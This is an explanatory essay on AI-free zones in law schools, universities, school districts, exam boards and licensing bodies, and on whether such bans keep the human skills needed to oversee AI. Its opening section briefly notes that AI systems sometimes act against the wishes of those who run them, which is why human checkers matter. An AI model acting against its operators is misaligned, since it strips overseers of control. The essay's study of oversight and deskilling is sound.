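# AI-free zones in universities, courts, exam boards and journals, and whether they preserve human competence

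## What is an AI-free zone, and what has it to do with overseeing AI?

An AI-free zone is a place, task or period in which an institution bans artificial intelligence (AI) or limits it to minor help such as spell-checking. The rules mostly target generative AI, meaning chatbots and agents that can write an essay, a legal argument, a computer program or a review of a scientific paper. Universities, exam boards, courts, and scientific journals and conferences all keep such zones. A university lecturer may have students write an essay by hand in a supervised room. Exam boards keep AI out of the exam hall, and Ofqual, England's exams regulator, told them in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) to have invigilators trained to spot misuse of wearable devices. Guidelines for Quebec's courts reserve judicial decisions for judges. The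 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all.

Most arguments about these rules concern cheating, fairness or privacy, but one concerns the safety of AI. AI systems make mistakes and sometimes act against the wishes of the people who run them, so governments and companies rely on human experts to check them and, if necessary, stop them. If those experts learn and do all their work with AI, their expertise may not last. An AI-free zone might preserve it, but whether it does depends partly on what the institution wanted the ban to achieve.

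### What a ban is for

People use a grade or a licence to judge what a stranger can do, and it is worthless for that if a machine did the work. The Office for Students, which regulates England's universities, is concerned with this kind of certification. According to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026), generative AI can produce high-scoring work without showing whether the student has the skills. The usual answer is secure assessment, in which candidates are supervised so that the examiner knows the work is their own.

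Courts have a different concern. Someone who loses a case can ask for the judge's reasons and appeal against them, but this right means little if a machine made the decision and the judge only signed it. The objection would apply even if the machine made better decisions than the judge. Journals and conferences also need to protect confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a commercial chatbot has given someone else's work to a company.

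Another purpose is to preserve skill, which people easily confuse with certification because the same officials often speak for both. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, is one of them. Ofqual wrote to the exam boards about the authenticity of coursework and public confidence in qualifications. On the same day, Whittaker (2026), in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, presented Bauckham's argument about skill, that pupils "risk trading a short-term grade for a longer-term gap". A month earlier, Bauckham had told a conference of school leaders that "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI was an "assault" on human potential, according to *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (Tes, 2026).

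A rule that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for another. If a journal gives its reviewers a language model that runs on the journal's own servers, the manuscripts stay confidential, but the reviewers may never again have to find the flaw in an argument unaided. A judge who reads an AI-drafted memo on the law, thinks it over and signs a decision is accountable for that decision but has missed the practice of working out the law from the sources.

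Certifying skill is also different from maintaining it. A supervised exam shows what a candidate could do on one afternoon. It gives candidates a reason to practise beforehand, but it doesn't show whether they can still do the same work twenty years into an engineering career. An exam board that drops long essays because AI can write them protects the grade but removes a task on which pupils used to practise. An hour a week of unmarked work without AI might do a good deal for skill, even though it certifies nothing. The number of bans is therefore a poor guide to how much expertise they protect.

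### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about expertise is much older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt with automation in process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks the human operator is slow and unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

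Operators need practised skills to take over from a machine. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings above and below the target. The sense of timing this takes fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a novice. They cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy last action. They also have to relearn the skill at a bad time, because they take over just when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

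It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge held that people build that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, that they recall it quickly only if they use it often, and that they retain little from classroom theory without practice. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Later writers on AI have had reason to take up this concern.

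Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, they would have to pay for practice on simulators instead. The hands-on period is in effect an AI-free zone. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators seem to have missed controlling the process themselves. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

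Monitoring the machine is a separate problem, and practice does less to solve it. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator doesn't have time to redo the computer's work, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the job, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and suggested making the machine decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. Arguments for AI-free practice that cite Bainbridge need to address this part of the paper too.

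### Four terms, and what oversight involves

Researchers in medical education now call the two losses in Bainbridge's account deskilling and never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines deskilling as regression through disuse. For example, a programmer who used to find faults by reading the code might leave that job to AI for two years and then be unable to do it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill that should have formed, as when a trainee lawyer has AI draft every contract from the first day and never learns to draft one. An occasional session without AI might be enough to refresh a deskilled expert's skill, but someone who never had the skill presumably needs something closer to an apprenticeship.

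Both can begin with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Drivers do this when they follow satellite navigation instead of remembering the way, and shoppers do it, harmlessly, when they write a list. Offloading becomes a problem when the task was also the practice that kept up a skill the person still needs.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might notice a shadow on a scan but let it pass because the AI marked the scan clear. Keeping people skilled therefore does not fully protect against AI errors, because someone with the skill to spot an error may still accept the AI's output.

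*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. It distinguishes handover, where a person takes over from a failing system, from error detection, where a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, in which people rely on the AI when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either alone. Different people may also oversee the same system in different ways. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct the AI's report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in accuracy across thousands. Reading scans without AI is obviously relevant to the radiologist's job, but it is less clear how it would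 help with the designer's.

### When AI writes the code

Bainbridge's picture now fits software engineering, a large and highly skilled profession. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production in 2026, and the company's leadership put the share above 90% when scripts and experiments were included. The Decoder, which reported these figures, also quoted an employee who had written no code for about five months. Anthropic repeated the 90% figure in its October filing for a stock-market listing, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The company also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The engineers mainly direct and review. They are overseeing a system that helps to build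 its own successors, so their ability to judge its work matters well beyond one firm.

Many of them learned to program by hand, as Bainbridge's former manual operators learned to run a plant by hand. Their successors may not have that background. The analogy is imperfect because a chemical plant can run out of control in seconds, whereas a reviewer can usually set code aside, test it and return to it later. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. It is uncertain how far reviewers still have that advantage. According to figures in The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a reviewer with eight times as much to read would be under time pressure too.

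Several recent papers extend the argument to AI in general. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because reliable oversight needs mental capacities that long use of AI wears down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more concerned with juniors. People build expertise by repeating narrow, routine tasks, which firms are most likely to hand to AI first, and this could leave a manager able to delegate a job but unable to judge the result. For science, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students keep running experiments whose outcome a model has already predicted correctly, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. It argues that students will need the intuition when an AI system reports something nobody expected.

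### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's capacities and limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

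Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) complains that the Act specifies the presence of a human without specifying the conditions of that human's competence. That is slightly unfair, since Article 26 does demand competence, but neither article sets a level of skill, a test of it or any amount of practice without AI. A hospital could formally comply with a radiologist who was competent when appointed and has not read a scan unaided since. The paper recommends scheduling unaided practice and measuring unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without AI. In defence and aerospace, that measure would count as a sign of readiness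 alongside the state of the equipment.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same regulation also softened a duty already in force. Organisations that previously had to ensure their staff were literate in AI must now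 take measures to support the development of that literacy. Writing software is not itself on the high-risk list, so the competence requirement will not apply to most of the engineers who review AI-written code.

### The argument in four links

The case that AI-free zones protect human oversight needs four things to be true together:

1. The people under the rule obey it.
2. Practice without AI keeps up their skill, or builds it in those who never had it.
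3. The skill they practise is the one that overseeing AI requires.
4. The people who have the skill are in a position to use it, with enough time and authority to act on what they find.

Each can fail while the rest hold. Students may get round a ban that would have helped them learn. An expert may practise conscientiously, but too rarely to stay sharp. A programmer may write excellent code by hand and still miss the kind of error that AI makes. The AI's work may also be so far beyond any human's that checking it becomes the impossible task Bainbridge described. And a company may train its reviewers well, then give them ten minutes to check a day's output, or no power to block a release.

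The argument needs all four links to hold, so it is less likely to be right than even its weakest link. If each link independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole argument would have only about a 41% chance. These figures are illustrative, and in practice each link is a matter of degree. Partial compliance with a ban may still preserve some skill, and a reviewer who catches a third of the serious errors is still useful. But strong evidence for one link, such as evidence that students learn more when they work without AI, is not enough to establish the whole argument. Even if the argument fails, not every ban is pointless, because an exam can certify a candidate and a court can answer for its judgment whether or not anyone involved ever oversees an AI system.

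## What do universities and schools forbid, and why?

Universities and schools rarely ban AI everywhere. Most keep it out of one part of a student's work, such as the classroom or the final exam, and either allow it in the rest or trust students to follow the rules. How much they restrict AI depends partly on whether they want to build students' skills or only to measure them.

### Classrooms without devices

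The University of Chicago Law School is piloting a ban on laptops, tablets and phones in every core first-year course during the 2026–27 academic year to keep AI out of the classroom. Professors can appoint "scribes" to take notes on a device for the class or allow devices for activities such as in-class polls, and the school makes exceptions for disabled students. Students take their exams in class, without the internet, electronic files or apps.

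At home, the same students may ask a chatbot to explain background concepts or write practice problems. In their legal research and writing course, they write without AI throughout the year but also use it to research, revise drafts and rehearse oral arguments. They review both the writing and the AI use with their instructors. After the first year, the device ban still applies by default, but each professor can lift it. Students must now also answer a professor's questions in person about the long research paper required for the degree.

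The school is strictest in the first year partly because new students are least able to judge AI output. By the end of that year, it wants them to be able to review, assess and improve what AI tools produce. This goal is closer to the third link in the argument for AI-free zones, that people practise the skill needed for oversight, than those of most education policies, which tend to focus on the student's own reading and writing.

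According to TaxProf Blog, the University of Georgia's law school has also made its first-year classrooms laptop-free, while the University of Toronto's has a framework for instructors who choose to do so. Toronto's main concern is that students who type comprehensive notes cannot think deeply about the material or join in the discussion. That concern would have applied equally in 2015, so if students in device-free classes do learn more, the absence of AI may not be the reason.

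Berkeley's law school forbids much more. Its students may not use AI to "conceptualize, outline, draft, revise, and edit" their work for courses and exams, according to TechSpot's *UChicago Law bans laptops and phones for first-year students* (2026). But professors can't see whether a student outlined an essay with a chatbot at home. In June 2026, Robert Chesney, dean of the University of Texas School of Law, told staff to treat class time as "the sole context in which a professor can be certain" that a student is learning without AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). Chesney seems to have had the problem of unseen AI use in mind.

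The University of Chicago imposed similar rules in autumn 2026 on social science courses in the Core, its general-education programme. ThePrint's *UChicago bans AI, laptops and phones in core social science courses* (2026) describes a ban on laptops, phones, smartwatches, other wearables and recorded lectures. Students must also do their assignments without AI, although faculty can approve exceptions for work such as analysing a dataset, and disabled students can still use it. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026), a newsletter about AI in teaching, reports that the rules also require human scholars to write every syllabus and allow instructors to use AI grading only to test it against human grading. Grading the work themselves keeps instructors in practice at finding the weak step in an argument, which may matter as much for oversight as anything the students do.

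In the same September, every Chicago student received free access to Claude. The university's president, Paul Alivisatos, had announced the arrangement in June (Tozal, 2026, *University of Chicago gave everyone AI*). A university spokesperson pointed out that having access does not make every use permissible. The two policies are compatible, just as a student can own a calculator and leave it at home for a mental arithmetic test. However, the Core's ban is harder to enforce outside the classroom, where instructors can't see whether students are using AI. Mark Payne, who teaches classics and comparative literature at Chicago, found students using AI to generate their comments for class discussion. He still has not banned it, because a ban would be unenforceable, according to the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper.

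### Supervised marks at UCL and Sydney

The law faculty at University College London (UCL) assesses at least half of every taught module securely, for example through in-person exams and oral assessments, according to Legal Futures' *Law school sets minimum “secure” assessments to combat GenAI*. In the remaining coursework, students may not use AI that creates or alters content unless the module's convenor authorises it for a teaching reason. The faculty presented the policy partly as a return to practice before the pandemic, which had forced a large shift to coursework.

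The University of Sydney disagrees with banning AI in coursework. It once let teachers decide whether students could use AI, but in 2025 it began to divide all its assessment into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place under in-person supervision, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. Open assessments include most essays, projects and take-home quizzes, and teachers cannot ban AI in them. "Any unenforceable restriction damages assessment validity", the university argues in its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*. If some students obey a ban and others ignore it, their marks partly measure obedience, and the honest students may do worse. This objection could apply to UCL's coursework ban, but to no more than half of a module's marks.

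Assessments in Sydney's secure lane can allow AI, although the university expects many of them to prohibit it. For example, an architecture student might use an image generator in a supervised mock meeting with a client, because architects already use such tools at work.

The University of Sydney considers it too expensive, inconvenient and intrusive to supervise assessments in every course, and wants secure assessments at milestones in a degree instead. Its students made more than 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024 and sat about 287,000 exams and in-semester tests, according to *The Sydney Assessment Framework*. Supervisors must now look out for smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones.

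A Sydney student could therefore take several courses in a row without having to do anything unaided. The university says students who use AI to skip the learning will fail the secure tests later. That should deter students who plan ahead, as long as the tests are hard enough and come early enough for a student to recover from failing one. Sydney recommends spreading the tests through the degree, possibly with one at the end of each year.

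### Two American school districts

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, both announced restrictions on AI in early September 2026. New York's is a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI that affects nearly 600,000 children, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*. It applies from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. The City of New York (2026) announced that the ban covers all software that puts generative AI in front of students. The city also prohibits companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade.

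The Los Angeles school district has closed generative AI platforms to students of all ages for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews how schools use them and what safeguards they need. Students aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after completing digital citizenship training and reading the district's policy, according to K-12 Dive.

These bans concern never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, because a seven-year-old has no essay-writing skill to lose. They are also much harder to enforce than a rule about one room. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, concluded that it would be very difficult for districts to technically remove AI when companies are building it into so many digital tools. The Los Angeles moratorium applies to district-owned devices, according to Education Week (2026), so it does not cover a teenager's own phone.

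### Skill, fairness and the value of the degree

The University of Chicago's reasons are mostly about skill. William Hubbard, who chairs the law school's AI committee, accepts that shortcuts are useful at work but thinks they do great damage in education, "when the whole point is to do things the hard way" (University of Chicago Law School, *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy*). Jenny Trinitapoli, who oversees the social sciences Core and wrote its policy, wants to "first equip students to read, write, and think without dependence on AI". The Korea Times' *Good call, University of Chicago* (2026) also quotes her larger aim of preparing students for life as a free person. New York City Public Schools tells parents that generative AI makes it easier for children to bypass thinking they need to do themselves. The city also cites safety, and Klein traces both districts' bans to parents' worries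 about technology in schools generally.

Fairness comes up mainly in arguments over enforcement. Sydney says that nobody can detect AI use equitably, because some students have newer tools, know how to disguise the output or can pay someone to disguise it. UCL's law faculty lists fairness as an advantage of in-person exams.

The London School of Economics is more concerned with the value of its degrees. Its position for 2025–26 aims to protect "the rigour, integrity and value of an LSE degree" while teaching students to use AI. According to The Beaver's *Case Closed (Book)*, LSE's law school cited the value of the law degree when it changed its exam policy. The new policy let teachers choose their own exam format, including open-book exams where suitable, so concern for a degree's value does not necessarily lead to a ban.

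UCL gives both kinds of reason. Its law faculty puts the integrity of its degrees ahead of variety in assessment, but Michael Veale, who co-wrote the policy, argues mainly from learning. In Times Higher Education's *Permanent ‘training wheels’ of AI ‘inhibits student learning’* (2025), Veale compares AI to training wheels that the student never takes off. He says alumni remember being frightened and not knowing the answer, in a mock trial or a legal advice clinic for example, and then finding that they could cope. He argues that having AI help at those moments would take that experience away.

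### The cloister and the starship

The historian Niall Ferguson has proposed dividing a university in two. In the "cloister", students would have no devices. They would read printed books, discuss them in person, write by hand and take oral and written exams. In the "starship", they would use AI as freely as they liked. This division would be easier to enforce than a list of permitted and forbidden uses, because a supervisor can see which part a student is in, but nobody can tell whether a student used a chatbot to "brainstorm" an essay or to write it.

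Chicago has built something like this, with device-free classes alongside free Claude accounts. Sydney also has two lanes, but it uses the secure lane mainly to check what students have learned elsewhere, whereas Ferguson's students would do their learning in the cloister itself. The cloister seems better for preserving skill, since students would get far more practice there, but it would need more staff and rooms. Students would also have to finish their cloister work there, because they could use AI on an essay they took home.

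### Do students obey?

Researchers at Cornell University studied more than 95,000 students at 20 US universities and found that 37% used generative AI at least monthly and 9% reported cheating with it. The 9% figure is probably an underestimate, because people tend to under-report their misconduct even in anonymous surveys. Some students may also not know that they broke a rule. The same use of a chatbot could be misconduct at Berkeley's law school and ordinary coursework at Sydney.

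Even the first figure depends on when researchers ask and whom they ask. Other surveys put student use at between two-thirds and 90%, according to Duke Kunshan University. These numbers don't measure compliance, which would require knowing how many of the students were under a ban and whether they used AI in the courses that banned it.

Software that claims to detect AI-written text, an alternative to self-report, has a poor record on student writing. In 2023 a Stanford team ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Some newer detectors are much more accurate, but universities mark so much work that even a small error rate matters. If every student at Sydney had been honest in 2024, a detector with a 1% false-positive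 rate would still have flagged about 22,000 of the university's 2.2 million submissions.

A student flagged for using AI has no obvious way to prove their innocence. Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who helped draft AI guidelines at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that faculty had become more hesitant to report violations for fear of accusing someone unfairly. According to the guidelines, a blanket ban "is not a viable policy" unless faculty also change how they teach and assess. Many faculty have dropped take-home exams, and some now have students do their homework in class. Veale said that UCL, too, had avoided "the game of detection".

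Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has stopped grading homework for correctness because rules against AI use can't be enforced. A chatbot's proof now earns no more marks than an honest failed attempt, so homework is practice again and the teacher no longer has to check who used AI. Students who want to avoid the work still can, however. Sydney keeps marks on its open assessments to motivate effort, though it thinks that simple pass/fail grading may suit many of them. Comparing the exam results of Borcherds's students with those of earlier classes could show whether they do more real mathematics or just less homework.

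### The case against

The most common objection to banning AI is about jobs. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), more than two-thirds of surveyed students said AI would matter to their careers, but only 25% thought MIT was preparing them adequately to use it, according to Duke Kunshan University. The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, argued that students from AI-free classrooms would soon join teams in which prompting an AI was second nature. It cited the investment firm Carlyle, where 90% of the 2,300 employees use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Ohio State University has acted on this concern. It wants every undergraduate, beginning with the class of 2029, to graduate fluent in using AI in their own field.

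Veale replies that a separate module can't teach "using AI well", because that depends on foundational skills that students don't get by using AI. Veale also said in 2025 that AI adoption was slowing, which has not held up, since Chicago's law school now expects many or most of its first-year students to spend their summers in workplaces that want them to use AI. But the point about foundations doesn't depend on adoption slowing, and if anything it becomes more important as AI drafts more of the work that lawyers must check. The Chicago faculty adds that today's tools may be obsolete by the time current students enter practice. These replies are plausible claims about how people learn, but experiments on learning with AI are better evidence for or against them than any university's policy.

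The disagreement is over how many hours to give unaided work and AI training, and which should come first. Chicago's law students must both write without AI and learn to use it in the same course. An AI fluency programme could likewise begin with some unaided work.

Disabled students have a more specific complaint. Some need a laptop or an AI tool to take part in class, and manufacturers are adding generative AI to hearing aids, so a rule against "AI wearables" could prohibit a device that a student needs to hear the lecture. Every Chicago policy described here has an exception for disability. That solves the legal problem, but a student with the only laptop in a device-free room has in effect told everyone about a disability. Chicago's scribes may help a little, because a few other people then have laptops open too. Sydney wants its open assessments to suit as many students as possible from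 the start, so that fewer need special adjustments.

Others object to the return of exams because exams measure what someone can do quickly, in an artificial setting, and leave out the slow work of research and redrafting. Chicago's law school concedes that this is true of supervised writing in general. It thinks students need experience of sustained, independent effort over days and weeks, and it was unwilling to give up the long paper just because AI can write one. Its compromise is to have students work alone for weeks and then defend their paper in an oral discussion. A student could still let AI write the paper and study it before the discussion, but would at least have to understand it. UCL defends exams on different grounds, arguing that extended assessments with overlapping deadlines are stressful too.

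### Has anyone measured the results?

None of these institutions appears to have tested its students' unaided skills before and after a ban. Chicago's law school relies partly on earlier experience. Some of its professors had banned devices in their classes for years, and many professors and students reported better discussion and learning. Instructors at Oakland University in Michigan say their students responded enthusiastically to a device-free classroom and talked more freely with each other. These reports are encouraging, but they come largely from teachers who chose the policy because they believed in it, and livelier discussion does not show that students' skills improved.

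Chicago's pilot will not settle the matter by itself, because it covers every first-year section at once and leaves no similar students with laptops for comparison. Grades cannot show an improvement either, because the school marks on a strict curve, which keeps the overall spread of grades roughly constant however much the class learns. The New York and Los Angeles districts are restricting screen time and AI in the same year, so it will be hard to tell which change affected a child's reading.

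A better test would not be expensive. The law school could give each new class a legal problem to solve by hand in September and a similar one in May, then compare the students' progress with that of students at a law school that still allows laptops. To measure something closer to oversight, instructors in its writing course could plant errors in an AI-drafted memo and count how many each student finds at the beginning and end of the year.

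## How do exam boards and licensing bodies keep AI out of assessment?

In England, a handful of exam boards set and mark GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A levels, taken at about 18. Most of the marks come from written papers in a supervised hall. The rest come from non-exam assessment, usually called coursework, which pupils do over weeks or months, partly at home. In A level history, for example, each pupil researches and writes an essay of several thousand words, worth a fifth of the final mark. The pupil's own teacher marks it and the board checks a sample.

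Exam boards can keep AI out of the exam hall by keeping devices out. Coursework depends much more on pupils' honesty, and Ofqual has become less confident in coursework during 2026.

### Coursework in England

On 3 March, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, wrote in *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) that coursework is meant to help pupils learn as well as to assess them, and that a pupil who has AI do the work misses the learning. If the pupil doesn't disclose the use of AI, the mark is wrong too. Bauckham asked the boards to authenticate work more rigorously and to make full use of their sanctions. The boards had reported few cases, but pupils had been telling Bauckham in person that they used AI without telling their teachers, according to Booth's *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* (2026).

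In April, Ofqual advised the boards on which assessments are most exposed. Its *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) lists long tasks, unsupervised work, internet access and extended writing among the risk factors, and the history essay has all four. High stakes tempt pupils to cheat, but very low stakes are also a risk because pupils may think the rule hardly matters. If a board cannot find an effective and proportionate safeguard, it may have to replace or remove the assessment.

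By 18 November, Ofqual was preparing to propose changes to the coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications (language, literature, and the two combined). It would also consider other subjects. Bauckham told the boards that with unsupervised work, especially extended writing, it was "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" whether all of it was the student's own. He did not condemn coursework in general, since AI can't give a pupil's drama performance or build a table. Ahead of the first V-levels, new qualifications due in 2027, he planned to promise "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework, according to *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026).

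The November letter gave no details of the changes, but the obvious options all have drawbacks. Moving the marks to exams is the most secure, but it ends the long essay. A board could instead let pupils research freely and then write up under supervision. England tried something like this, called controlled assessment, in many GCSEs from 2009, but dropped it in the next round of reforms, partly because it took up so much teaching time. Supervision also doesn't stop pupils from memorising an essay that AI drafted. Ofqual warns that if the board cuts off the internet during the research as well, pupils may be unable to show the research skills the task was meant to assess.

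Teachers could also question pupils about what they have written. According to Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026), 55% of teachers plan to ask students to explain their work, but only where they have concerns. Ten minutes with every pupil in a class of 20 would take more than three hours, which seems manageable for one essay in a two-year course. But teachers also want their own classes to get good grades, so a board might need to send someone else to ask the questions.

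### Who gets caught

For now, teachers have to spot AI use by looking for an unfamiliar style, a sudden jump in quality or an essay much longer than expected. They then decide whether their suspicion is strong enough to report the pupil to the board. In the article that Whittaker presented, Bauckham called this an ethical burden as well as extra work. The boards also run detection software, but Ofqual tells them never to rely on the software's results alone.

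A pupil who hides AI use can lose the entire qualification, but very few are punished this way. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 100 proven cases of plagiarism involving AI in the summer 2025 exams, up from 85 a year earlier, among nearly 1.4 million students. About a fifth of plagiarism cases, with or without AI, led to the student losing the qualification, so probably no more than a few dozen students lost one over AI that summer. Across all offences, 1,125 students lost a qualification, most of them for reasons unrelated to AI.

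We can learn almost nothing about how many pupils cheated from a hundred cases among 1.4 million students. Many of the students had no long essay to submit, but pupils freely admit to using AI, and it is hard to believe that only a hundred of the rest misused it. The rise from 85 to 100 could reflect more cheating, better detection by teachers or chance. These figures are almost useless as evidence for the first link, that people obey the rule, and Ofqual's decision to change the assessments suggests that it does not find them reassuring either.

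### Keeping AI out of the hall

Boards catch many more pupils in the exam hall. Phones and other communication devices featured in 2,225 cases in summer 2025, or 44% of all student malpractice. Where that was the only offence, the student lost the qualification in 24% of cases, up from 18% the year before. These penalties are harsher than those for plagiarism, although many of these students may simply have forgotten to hand in a phone. An invigilator who finds a phone has proof of an offence, which a teacher with only a suspiciously good essay lacks.

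Wearable devices threaten this advantage. Smart glasses can photograph a question, send it to a language model and show the answer on the lens. Sellers advertise them on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, along with invisible earpieces and vibrating dog collars (Kenney, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, 2026). In a controlled test in Hong Kong, AI glasses scored 92.5% in an undergraduate exam (Times Higher Education, *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic*, 2026). Researchers at Deakin University in Australia think institutions may be unable to keep such devices out (Times Higher Education, *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn*, 2026).

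Ofqual wants the invigilators' training in place for the summer 2027 exams. It also asked the boards to explain by the end of November 2026 what else they would do, since invigilators alone won't be enough. The College Board, which runs the SAT, a US university admissions test, has simply banned smart glasses. Candidates whose smart glasses have prescription lenses must wear another pair, according to Android Authority's *Your awesome plan for SAT smart glasses cheating just got shut down* (2026).

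China goes much further for the gaokao, its university entrance exam, which 12.9 million people registered for in 2026. In its yearly notice on university admissions, *教育部关于做好2026年普通高校招生工作的通知* (2026), the Ministry of Education told provinces in January to install smarter security gates, block radio signals more strongly and play back the video from exam rooms. Guangdong province had candidates take off their glasses at security and put them on a desk for supervisors to inspect on camera. Anyone who brings in a device that can send or receive information is treated as having cheated, even if they don't use it, and loses their scores in every subject, according to The Star's *China to inspect eyeglasses to stop students cheating at gaokao exam* (2026). Officials therefore don't have to prove what a candidate did with the device.

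Chinese technology companies also switch off some AI features during exams. During the 2025 gaokao, Alibaba, Tencent and others disabled picture recognition or refused exam questions, according to Ding's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025) and later reports. ByteDance's Doubao still identified a photo of a landscape but rejected one of an exam question, while the Kimi chatbot rejected every image. In May 2026, ByteDance expected to suspend photo-based problem-solving again, although neither it nor Baidu had yet received official instructions, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

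The shutdown is a second barrier if someone gets a camera past the gates. But several of these companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can still run a copy. The shutdown would also be hard to adopt in England, where the exam season lasts for weeks and people not taking exams would be inconvenienced for much longer than the few days of the gaokao.

Gaokao candidates are not allowed to use AI in the exam hall, but exam sites can use it to help invigilate. All 15 sites in the city of Yangjiang did so in 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

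### Accountants and doctors

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has exam centres in more than 90 countries, has mostly stopped letting candidates sit exams at home. Since March 2026 candidates have had to take its scheduled exams in a centre unless their country has none, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. The same rule now covers its on-demand exams, except for sittings that students had already paid for. One diploma, in sustainability, is still available online everywhere.

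In its own explanation, ACCA cites only evolving technology and exam security. But its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating systems were advancing faster than the safeguards and AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. The chartered accountancy institutes in England and Wales and in Scotland still allow some online exams, according to The Accountant, even though the English institute said in 2024 that reports of cheating were rising.

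Conditions are stricter for American doctors, most of whom must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination to get a licence. Candidates take its computer-based tests at commercial test centres, where they leave phones and smartwatches in a locker and staff inspect their glasses at check-in and after each break. The medical examiners had less to change than ACCA when AI arrived, because they had never let candidates take these tests at home.

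### What a pass certifies

A supervised exam measures performance on only one day, and it can include only tasks that candidates can complete in the exam hall. A three-hour accountancy paper can test whether a candidate knows how to treat a lease, but it can't reproduce an audit that takes weeks and depends on noticing that two documents don't agree.

A board that moves all the marks into the exam hall, to be sure that pupils do the work themselves, may be cutting the part of the course that is closest to checking AI. A pupil who honestly does an unsupervised history essay has to find sources, work out which to trust, abandon an argument when the evidence goes against it, and rewrite. Someone checking a long report by an AI system has to do much the same, tracing claims to their sources and asking what is missing. History exams do ask pupils to evaluate extracts, but the extracts are short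 and the examiner has chosen them.

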